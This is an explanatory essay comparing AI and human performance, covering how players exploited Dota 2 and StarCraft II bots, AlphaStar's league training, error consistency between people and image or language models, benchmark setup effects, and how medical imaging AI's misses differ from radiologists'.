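In video games, as in poker, a program's results depend partly on how long its opponents have had to study it. An early example is OpenAI's bot for one-on-one Dota 2. In the full game, two teams of five players, each controlling one character called a hero, try to destroy a building in each other's base. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot beat three leading professionals 10–0, 6–0 and 2–0 in three days. Sumail, the top one-on-one player, called it unbeatable.

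OpenAI then let visitors to a tournament try to beat the bot by any means, and they played over 1,000 games. Three methods worked. One was to lure the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base into a chase around the map, until dozens were following and the bot's tower fell. Another was to buy two items that made the player faster than the bot at the start. The third was to land three to five hits with one spell in quick succession, which took a lot of skill. Several people rated 6,000–7,000 still managed it, although the professional who had lost 10–0 was rated about 10,000. *Open AI Five* (Kollortz, 2019) dates the first professional win with normal play to 7 September, about four weeks after the 10–0 match.

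### AlphaStar's exhibition matches

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and strategies.

In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each (*AlphaStar*, 2019). All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, although TLO normally plays Zerg. The professionals also had little chance to adapt because they faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game.

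In January 2019, MaNa won a rematch against a new version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. Earlier versions could observe everything visible to their units at once. DeepMind had rated the camera version above 7,000 on its internal leaderboard, well above either professional, but MaNa found that it managed its units badly when he harassed it, and he used this to win.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers three explanations for the new version's loss to MaNa. Using the camera may have been too hard for the program, it may have had too little training, or all the versions may have had obvious flaws that MaNa needed a few games to find. Korzekwa thinks the first two mattered most. The new version had only about as much training as the versions that played TLO, and those had lost 94% of their training games against the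 versions that later beat MaNa. One game can't settle the question, but later games against the public made the third explanation harder to dismiss.

### The anonymous ladder test

DeepMind next entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online ladder. It played only people who had agreed to take part, and they did not know when they were playing it. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports these results for the final version.

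| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

The comparison group was about 90,000 active players on the European server. With thirty games, each rating has a standard error of roughly 140 points, but so few players are rated this high that an error of that size would barely change the percentiles.

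The test gave opponents almost no chance to prepare. DeepMind had cut short the test of an earlier version because people had worked out which account it was using. The company then spread the final games over several accounts to help avoid identification. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

Players still found replays of games they believed were against AlphaStar. Korzekwa describes several mistakes in these games that skilled people almost never make. The program walled itself into its own base, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks, and kept using tactics that were failing. Some of the replays may come from weaker versions that DeepMind also tested. The replays show recurring flaws, but not how much a player would gain by studying those flaws.

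The forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"* claims that people can reliably beat AlphaStar with tactics designed against it, even though it beat Serral, then the top human player, in a best-of-five match. The post gives one game as an example and no win rate, which is weak evidence that people can win reliably.

### Why DeepMind trained exploiters

A program that learns only by playing its latest copy can get stuck in a cycle of strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each version beats the one before, so training results look like steady progress even if the program ends up where it started.

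DeepMind responded with league training, in which the program plays a large collection of current and past opponents. The league had three main agents, one for each race, which would eventually play people. It also had three main exploiters, whose only task was to beat the current main agents. An exploiter could be useless against everyone else, like the specialist S in the first section. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a frozen copy for the main agents to practise against. The exploiter was then reset to a network trained to imitate human games, and it searched for another weakness. Six more agents, called league exploiters, searched for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

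The main agents played about half their games against past players, chosen according to how much trouble they caused. If an agent beats a past player with probability x, that player's weight in the draw is

(1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three past players 100%, 90% and 50% of the time. Their weights are 0, 0.01 and 0.25, so the third gets 96% of the games. With equal weights, an agent that always lost to one past player in a hundred could still average close to 99%, and would have little reason to fix the problem.

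Vinyals and colleagues compared training methods in smaller experiments. Self-play alone produced an Elo rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 from combining it with games against past players. But the self-play agent averaged only a 46% win rate against the past version of itself that was hardest to beat, compared with 71% for the combined method. Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The opponents in these tests were other programs, so the gains may not carry over fully to games against people.

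The exploiters were also limited because they began from imitations of human play and had to find a weakness within a fixed amount of training. In the Rock Paper Shotgun interview *We spoke to Google about their AI*, Oriol Vinyals said an exploiter would probably slip through any gap in a wall. Training against such exploiters strongly rewards an agent for closing every gap, but an exploiter that wins by getting in does not train the agent to avoid trapping its own army. KataGo's self-play similarly gave it little practice with ring-shaped groups.

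### OpenAI Five and the public Arena

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the full five-against-five game, relied on self-play without exploiters. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In August 2018 it lost to two professional teams, paiN Gaming and Big God. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes weaknesses in that year's version, including poor responses to invisible heroes and to a blocked path.

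On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0, after eight times as much training as its 2018 version. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG opened with a line-up aimed at the program's supposed weaknesses. Preparing against an older version may not have helped much, since the new one won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version.

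After the match, OG's Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said he was sure his team would win at least one game out of five, and he expected them to be winning "very very reliably" if they could play 50 (quoted in Irpan, 2019). Irpan also predicted that somebody would find an unusual strategy the program couldn't handle.

OpenAI tested this by opening the program to the public for just over three days, in an event called the Arena. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing. Of the remaining 4,117 games, it won 4,075, or 99.0%.

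The average team played only about 2.3 games, so the win rate mostly measures how OpenAI Five did against people who were new to it. OpenAI Five lost 42 games, 10 of them to one team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Another 28 teams shared the other 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once.

The program did not learn during the Arena, so teams repeated whatever had worked for them, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. The first human win took 459 games and went to Alpha Red, a Thai professional team, in a 45-minute match. The loss may fit a weakness that Berner and colleagues describe in early versions, which fought constantly and could not recover once they fell behind. But 45 minutes is a normal length for a Dota game, so this single result is weak evidence about the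 final version.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the 115 people who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, well above most players. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the community had catalogued the program's weaknesses but had not found an exploit that was easy to carry out. This is a better result than the one-on-one bot's or KataGo's. But the search lasted only a few days, and the players could not train a program against a copy of OpenAI Five, as researchers did with KataGo.

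### Speed, camera and restricted rules

Some of the programs' success came from physical advantages. In his second game against AlphaStar, MaNa averaged 270 actions per minute, the usual measure of speed in StarCraft, and AlphaStar averaged 180. In their fastest five seconds, MaNa's rate was 615 and AlphaStar's was 495. But Korzekwa found that MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and a building, which did little, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, giving precise orders to individual units.

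Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. Their peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350, and he found none clearly above 450. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. He concludes that its speed probably affected the result substantially. DeepMind had attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking.

A commenter on the forum version of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* disputes the distinction, arguing that people can click fast enough to control units individually but can't decide what to do with each unit in time. If so, limiting the click rate removes only part of the machine's advantage, and it is unclear whether the rest is unfair, since the game also tests quick thinking.

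For the ladder, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it use a camera. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and often longer because it chose in advance when to look again. TLO, who had by then joined the project, thought its control was excellent but no longer superhuman. In one of DeepMind's smaller experiments, halving the permitted action rate lowered the agent's rating by only 4 Elo points, while removing the limit lowered it by 148. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an unrestricted agent spends its training refining unit control instead of learning varied strategies. The ladder result is therefore much better evidence of good strategy than the exhibition matches were.

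OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to a visual cue. It also received all the available information at every step, while people have to click around the map to find it. Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019) attributes the win over OG mostly to correct split-second decisions, such as judging exactly how long a hero could survive in a fight.

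The rules also helped the program. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and both sides had to choose from those. In a forum discussion started by gwern, one commenter pointed out that players usually counter early group attacks like the program's by sending fast heroes to undefended parts of the map, and that the heroes best suited to this were missing. Another noted that professionals had little reason to practise a version of the game with no tournaments. Other conditions worked against the program. OpenAI had to move it to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match, and fixed scripts chose which items it bought.

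Anonymity on the StarCraft ladder is harder to classify. It stopped people from using what they knew about AlphaStar, but AlphaStar did not know who its opponents were either, and people on the ladder often play anonymously. The conditions were reasonable for comparing how players perform against strangers, but professionals at a tournament usually know whom they will face.

### First-encounter and prepared-opponent ratings

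It therefore helps to separate two ratings. A first-encounter rating comes from games against opponents who have not studied the player, as on the anonymous ladder. A prepared-opponent rating comes from games against opponents who have had a stated amount of time, practice games and computer help to study the player.

Suppose someone rated 5,675 plays AlphaStar's Terran agent, rated 6,048. Under the ladder's rating model, that person should win about 26% of the games. If studying the agent raises this to 60%, AlphaStar's rating against that person is about 5,530. The ladder would still show 6,048, because its results against opponents who haven't studied it would be the same. If everyone prepared equally well, AlphaStar would fall from roughly 130th to 440th place among the 90,000 players. It would still rank above 99.5% of them, because a drop of about 500 points barely changes a percentile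 near the top.

A fair comparison would let opponents study the human too, but a person could adapt during the match. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could change only if their developers retrained them, as OpenAI did after a professional beat the one-on-one bot with an unusual item.

A commenter on the forum post about superhuman performance proposes reporting, for each program, the highest-ranked player it beats more than 40% of the time and the lowest-ranked player who beats it more than 60% of the time. If skill were all that mattered, the second player would rank above the first. The order is reversed for KataGo, which outplays professionals but loses to a prepared amateur. For OpenAI Five, OG is a reasonable candidate for the first player, although they played only two games. The team that won 10 times in the Arena might be the second, but only if it lost fewer than seven games. OpenAI retired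 the program from competition that month, so Sundstein's prediction about 50 games went untested.

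## Images and test questions: equal accuracy from different mistakes

Pictures and exam questions don't adapt to whoever is answering them, so the important difference between solvers here is which items they get wrong. Two solvers who both score 80 out of 100 may have missed the same 20 items or two completely different sets of 20.

Researchers measure this with error consistency. It compares how often two solvers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

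κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two solvers each get 80 of 100 items right and their mistakes are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both to be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. If they never miss the same item, they agree on 60 items, and κ is (0.60 − 0.68)/0.32 = −0.25. If they miss exactly the same items, κ is 1.

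| Misses in common | Observed agreement | κ | Items that at least one solver gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 | 96 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 91 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 85 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 | 80 |

A low κ helps if the two solvers check each other's work, like a radiologist and an AI that miss different tumours, provided that someone can tell who is right when they disagree. It also makes it risky to replace one solver with the other because their scores are equal.

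### People and networks looking at the same pictures

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied this measure to image recognition. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or car. Sixteen convolutional networks and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, classified the same pictures. All the networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

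Some of the pictures were ordinary photographs, and others were outlines or silhouettes. Another 1,280 combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people took part in the tests with altered pictures. These are the average values of κ for the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures (ResNet-50 is one of the standard networks).

| Pair | κ |
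|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

In the example of two solvers with 20 misses each, these values would mean that two people share about 9 misses, a person and either network share about 5, and the two networks share about 15. CORnet-S was the leading model of primate vision at the time, partly because it predicted neural activity in monkeys' brains so well, but its mistakes were much more like an ordinary network's than like people's.

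However, people were much more accurate than the networks on these pictures. They named the object's shape about 78% of the time, and ResNet-50 only 18%. With a gap that large, they have to disagree often, so if only the shape counts as correct, κ between ResNet-50 and an average person can't exceed about 0.12. The κ of 0.068 is low, but comparing it with 0.331 exaggerates the difference.

Ordinary photographs allow a fairer comparison, because people and networks both got about 96% of them right. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks differed in strategy as much on these photographs as on the altered pictures, except for silhouettes, where the difference was smaller. Networks that did better on ImageNet agreed less with people about which photographs were hard. But only two people took the photograph test, and at 96% accuracy there are few mistakes to compare.

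Training affects which mistakes a network makes. Standard networks classify images mostly by texture. One that had learned to use shape instead reached a κ of 0.195 with people, although part of the increase came from its higher accuracy. In a 2021 follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested newer networks on distorted images. The best were more accurate than people on most of the image sets. Networks trained on ten to a thousand times as many images made mistakes more like people's, but a substantial gap remained.

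### The same wrong answer every time

Kappa is calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong. It doesn't show whether two solvers who miss the same question gave the same wrong answer, or whether one would give the same wrong answer every time while the other was guessing.

*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the wrong answers that people and GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave on a psychological test. Test-takers look at a photograph of someone's eyes and pick, from four words, the one that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. GPT-4o did better than people when the photographs were upright and worse when they were upside down. Inverting the photographs reduced people's accuracy by about 15% and GPT-4o's by more than 50%.

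The test is so widely used that GPT-4o might have been trained on it. Strachan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a newer version, published after the model's training data ended. They compared 400 people with 400 runs of GPT-4o, half with upright photographs and half with inverted ones. The pattern was the same, and GPT-4o did worse than random guessing on the inverted photographs.

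When GPT-4o was wrong, it tended to choose the same wrong word across runs, while people's mistakes were spread more evenly over the three wrong options. Its mistakes were fairly similar to people's for upright photographs but not for inverted ones. People who misjudged a threatening face usually called it angry, whether it was upright or inverted. GPT-4o also chose "angry" when it misjudged the upright face, but it called the inverted one scared, which was the mistake people were least likely to make.

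GPT-4o scored higher than people on upright photographs, and its scores varied less, which could have made its mistakes more uniform. To check this, Strachan and colleagues drew 500 groups of 200 people from an earlier study with over 9,000 participants, choosing each group so that the average and spread of its scores matched GPT-4o's on upright photographs. GPT-4o's mistakes were still far more uniform than those of a typical group.

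Some of this difference comes from comparing 200 runs of one model with 200 different people. One person who took the test 200 times might also repeat the same mistakes. But the comparison still matters in practice because many users rely on the same model. If half of a group of people read a face correctly and the rest split among three wrong words, the group's most common answer is right. Asking GPT-4o 200 times doesn't help if it chooses the same wrong word each time.

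### Questions that people find easy

GPT-4o and the networks of 2020 are now old. Studies of newer models often start with questions that people answer easily and look for the ones that models miss.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *HumanSightBench* from questions about pictures that three people had each answered correctly on their own. They then removed questions that models had already mastered, which left 2,876. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved only 65.6%, even though one right answer in three tries counted as solving a question. No model scored above 27.5% on counting objects. Models with similar overall scores had different strengths. Qwen-3.8-Max was less than two points behind GPT-6 Astra overall but beat it at reading text in images, by 62.7% to 58.0%.

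A test like this can't measure error consistency. If one side gets everything right, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the other side's accuracy, so κ is always zero. The test can reveal mistakes that models make and people don't, but not the reverse.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models answer easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam's 544 questions are grouped into families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

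Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the five best of 18 models got 96–98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a question family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

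Occasional slips would account for much of the drop from about 97% to 86%. A person or model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes falling at random, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The 86% figure is still more useful to anyone who wants to leave a task to a model without checking each answer.

The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also affects the scores. They kept an original question only if five models from the first half of 2026, trying it four times each, made at least one mistake. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure would seem absurd. Models' accuracy on easy questions in general is therefore probably higher than 96–98%. Kelly and colleagues did not look for questions on which people make mistakes and models hardly ever do, such as long multiplications,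 and a test full of those would make people look unreliable.

### One model with two scores

A model's mistakes can also depend on how testers run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives results for two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that they still fit.

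| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result on each setup | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to reach 100%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning preserved.

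Most of these failures therefore came from limits on what the models could remember, not from the difficulty of the puzzles. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions under which people played. The standard setup, however, puts models from different companies under the same conditions. Either score can be the right one to quote, depending on the intended use, but OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the 99.9%.

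ARC Prize found that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Someone who saw only the standard score would probably not have guessed this.

### Questions that are harder for one group

On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The SimpleBench site has since crossed out its claim that people outperform every model. These similar scores don't show whether the model falls for the same tricks as people.

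Such a tie may also depend on the mix of questions, as it did for the language models OpenBuddy and Smaug. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) finds that the mix of easy and hard questions in 25 popular benchmarks often differs from the mix that matters in practice.

Test designers often use the Mantel-Haenszel method to find differential item functioning, where a question is harder for one of two equally able groups. The method sorts test-takers by total score and compares the groups within each score band. Suppose that, among those who got 30 of 40 questions right, 80% of people and 50% of language models answered question 12 correctly. The people's odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 and the models' are 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 4. The method then combines the ratios from all the score bands into one. A combined ratio near 1 means the question is about equally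 hard for both groups. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE, treats a ratio of about 1.9 or more as large.

Unlike κ, this check identifies the questions on which two groups differ. But it uses the total score to measure ability, so it can't detect an advantage that applies equally to every question. If half the questions favour people and the other half favour models, the totals may match even though the groups have quite different abilities. The results also depend on which models are tested, since 200 runs of one model are less varied than 200 people.

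Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), in *Applying IRT to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses to Multiple-Choice Assessments*, used a related method to look for students who cheat with chatbots. They tested whether each set of answers fitted the pattern expected from human results, in which people who get hard questions right usually get easy ones right too. Answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini differed from students' answers and from one another in ways that a total score would not have revealed.

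*StateSight* (2026) describes a simpler comparison for spatial puzzles. Thirty adults attempted the same 60 items. An item counts as easy for people if at least 80% got it right and hard if fewer than 70% did. The paper also groups the items by how many of two models solved them. This separates puzzles that are hard only for models from those that are hard for everyone. However, the comparison does not match people and models on overall ability, and with only thirty people, chance will put some items in the wrong group.

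### Predicting which questions a model will miss

Unusual mistakes do less damage if users know when to expect them. To study how people form these expectations, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether it would get a different question right. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks. This kind of inference often works for people, since someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add fractions, but it worked less well for language models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a few good answers led people to trust them on too many other questions.

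*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But even on the easiest questions, users could rely neither on the model to be right nor on people to notice its mistakes. Earlier models often avoided answering. Later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, which people checking them frequently overlooked on hard questions.

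The way a model presents its answer can make it harder to predict whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when an explanation's wording reflected the model's confidence.

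The models in these experiments are now out of date, so their error rates don't apply to current ones. Newer evidence suggests that a model's correct answer to a question can still be a poor predictor of its answer to a reworded version. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on reworded questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median accuracy with the original wording was 93.8%. Yet the median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had first got right, and this share ranged from 8% to 82% across the models. The median model also correctly answered at least one rewording of 64% of the questions it had first got wrong.

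If a model's mistakes change with the wording of the questions, its κ with people will be lower, even if both find the same kinds of problem hard. Some of the difference between human and machine mistakes on a single test may therefore be chance. Repeating the test with new wordings and the same people would show how much of the difference persists.

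## Medical imaging: similar accuracy, different misses

A radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, can be wrong in two ways: by missing a disease or by reporting one that isn't there. Medical studies therefore usually give two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

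specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

Suppose 50 of 100 X-rays show a fracture. One reader finds 45 of the fractures and clears 40 of the normal X-rays, while another finds 40 and clears 45. Both are right on 85 X-rays, but the first has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, while the second has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

When a disease is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reported 115 breast cancers among 15,356 women in the German screening programme. A program that labelled every mammogram (breast X-ray) normal would have been 99.3% accurate and missed every cancer.

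Most imaging programs give each image a score, and users choose the cut-off above which an image counts as positive. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of Transpara, a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Per 10,000 examinations, a cut-off of 3 gave about 7,180 false alarms and 2 missed cancers, while a cut-off of 9 gave about 1,080 false alarms and 12 missed cancers. Researchers can often match a radiologist's sensitivity just by moving the cut-off, so equal sensitivity is weak evidence that a program and a radiologist find the same things.

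### How the mix of cases changes the comparison

As with the program and the doctor in the first section, two readers who are equally accurate on one mix of cases may differ on another, and either can be the more accurate one. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and a radiologist is right on 85% of both. If e is the share of easy cases, the AI's accuracy is 70 + 25e percent, which equals the radiologist's when e is 0.6.

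| Share of easy cases | AI | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 85% |
| 60% | 85% | 85% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 85% |

Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested SmartUrgences, a commercial tool that detects fractures, on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. It was right on 74.8% of examinations, compared with 90.1% in an earlier study of adults. In another study, of 478 children from the general population, the tool had done about as well as in adults, so the disease is more likely than age to have caused the drop. Bones that have broken and healed many times look unusual, and the tool was not specifically trained on such patients. However, Pauling and colleagues did not have a control group of children with healthy bones.

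How AI compares with radiologists can depend on the kind of study. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies of AI in breast screening. In experiments where radiologists read a prepared set of mammograms, the AI had a 0.87 chance of ranking a random cancer above a random healthy case, against 0.81 for the radiologists. When researchers compared AI with radiologists' past readings of everyone who came for screening, the two did about equally well. Prepared sets usually contain a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic sees, which may explain part of the difference. Radiologists may also read differently when no patient is waiting for the result.

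### Equal numbers of misses, unequal harm

Two readers can also miss the same number of abnormal images but cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose each misses 10 of 100 abnormal chest X-rays, so both have a sensitivity of 90%. The first misses nine old, healed rib fractures and one collapsed lung, and the second misses five of each. If missing a healed fracture counts as 1 unit of harm and missing a collapsed lung counts as 50, the first reader's misses total 59 units and the second's total 255.

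*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) compared the misses of radiology reports and a commercial AI tool on chest X-rays of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two specialists found something remarkable in 1,231 of the X-rays. The hospitals' original reports had missed 158 of these, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers then set the AI tool's cut-off so that it also missed 158. Another radiologist graded the misses without knowing which were the AI's.

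| Severity of the missed finding | AI | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

The grader rated a finding critical if, for example, they would have phoned the patient's doctor immediately, and insignificant if it belonged in the report but required no action. The difference in critical misses is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but the other two differences could be.

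Plesner's suggested explanation in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) is that radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's situation, which the AI did not consider. The study did not test this. Radiologists may also have noticed some trivial findings and left them out on purpose, which would add to their insignificant misses.

The tool could still be useful with a different cut-off. At a sensitivity of 95.4% or more, it had no more critical misses than the reports. It could correctly clear 53% of the unremarkable X-rays at 98% sensitivity, and 24% at 99.9%. A hospital that wanted the AI to clear X-rays by itself would therefore have to set the AI to a higher sensitivity than its radiologists achieve.

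Lehnen and colleagues found a similar pattern in breast cancer, though their evidence is weaker. Two radiologists read each mammogram and together found 105 of the 115 cancers. Transpara, working independently, found 102. The program alone flagged ten cancers, and the nine invasive ones among them were all of a type that usually grows slowly. The 13 cancers it missed included four triple-negative ones, an aggressive type that is hard to treat. But there were only 12 triple-negative cancers. The program found eight of them and an average radiologist about ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

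### Which images each side gets wrong

In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022) gave an earlier version of SmartUrgences ten mock British radiology examinations. Each had 30 X-rays, about half of them normal, and a pass mark of 90%. Twenty-six radiologists who had recently passed the real examination took the same tests.

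The AI and the radiologists had almost the same sensitivity, 83.6% and 84.1%, but the AI's specificity was 75.2%, compared with 87.3% for the radiologists. The AI was 79.5% accurate and passed two of the ten tests, while the average radiologist was 84.8% accurate and passed four. These figures exclude 41 images that the AI could not interpret, including some of the spine and abdomen. If those count as wrong, its accuracy falls to 68.7%.

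The AI misread 14 of the 148 images that more than 90% of the radiologists read correctly. It correctly read 10 of the 20 images that most radiologists misread. If its mistakes had been unrelated to the radiologists', it would have been right on about 80% of each set, or 118 of the 148 and 16 of the 20. Instead it was right on 134 and 10. So the images that were hard for the radiologists were mostly hard for the AI too, but it also made mistakes that hardly any recently qualified radiologist would make.

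In the brittle-bone study, seven radiologists read the images without the AI's help. At least five of them disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76 of these. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of the 76 and marked one that wasn't there in the other 24. In 7 of the 10 instances where the AI was right, the radiologists had reported a fracture where there was none. A single radiologist who disagreed with the AI would probably be right less often than this group was, because five who agree are more likely to be right than one alone.

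The pattern can differ when scans have many possible findings. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues (2025) compared an AI with four radiologists on 229 CT scans (three-dimensional X-rays) of the chest and abdomen, checked for 16 kinds of abnormality. The AI gave 262 false alarms and missed 161 findings. The radiologists each gave 5 to 27 false alarms but missed 470 to 562 findings. The AI made fewer errors in total than any of the radiologists, but at least 20 of its 23 most serious errors were misses, including eight missed liver lesions. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI.

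In mammography, researchers have not settled which cancers AI tends to miss. In one Swedish study that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, six of the seven cancers that an early version of Transpara missed were star-shaped masses in dense breasts. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either AI or people had missed. Those that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. But in the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the AI found 36 of 39 small cancers, while an average radiologist found 28. The pattern may depend on the program, its cut-off and the women screened.

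Zeng and colleagues also found that studies rarely report errors other than misses and false alarms. For example, a program can flag the correct breast but mark the wrong place in it. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes five breasts, containing eight cancers, that an AI would have correctly flagged. The AI marked the wrong location for four of the eight cancers. Scoring by breast counts all five as successes, but a radiologist who looked only where the AI pointed might dismiss the warning.

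### Do the two sides miss the same cases?

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial programs with radiologists on 3,409 brain scans from Moscow hospitals, 1,101 of which showed bleeding. The programs gave false alarms on 12.65% of the scans without bleeding, and the radiologists on 0.17%. One program produced more than half of the AI false alarms. The programs missed 45 haemorrhages and the radiologists missed 12, with no overlap. Khoruzhaya and colleagues call this complete complementarity and take it as a sign that people and AI make errors for different reasons.

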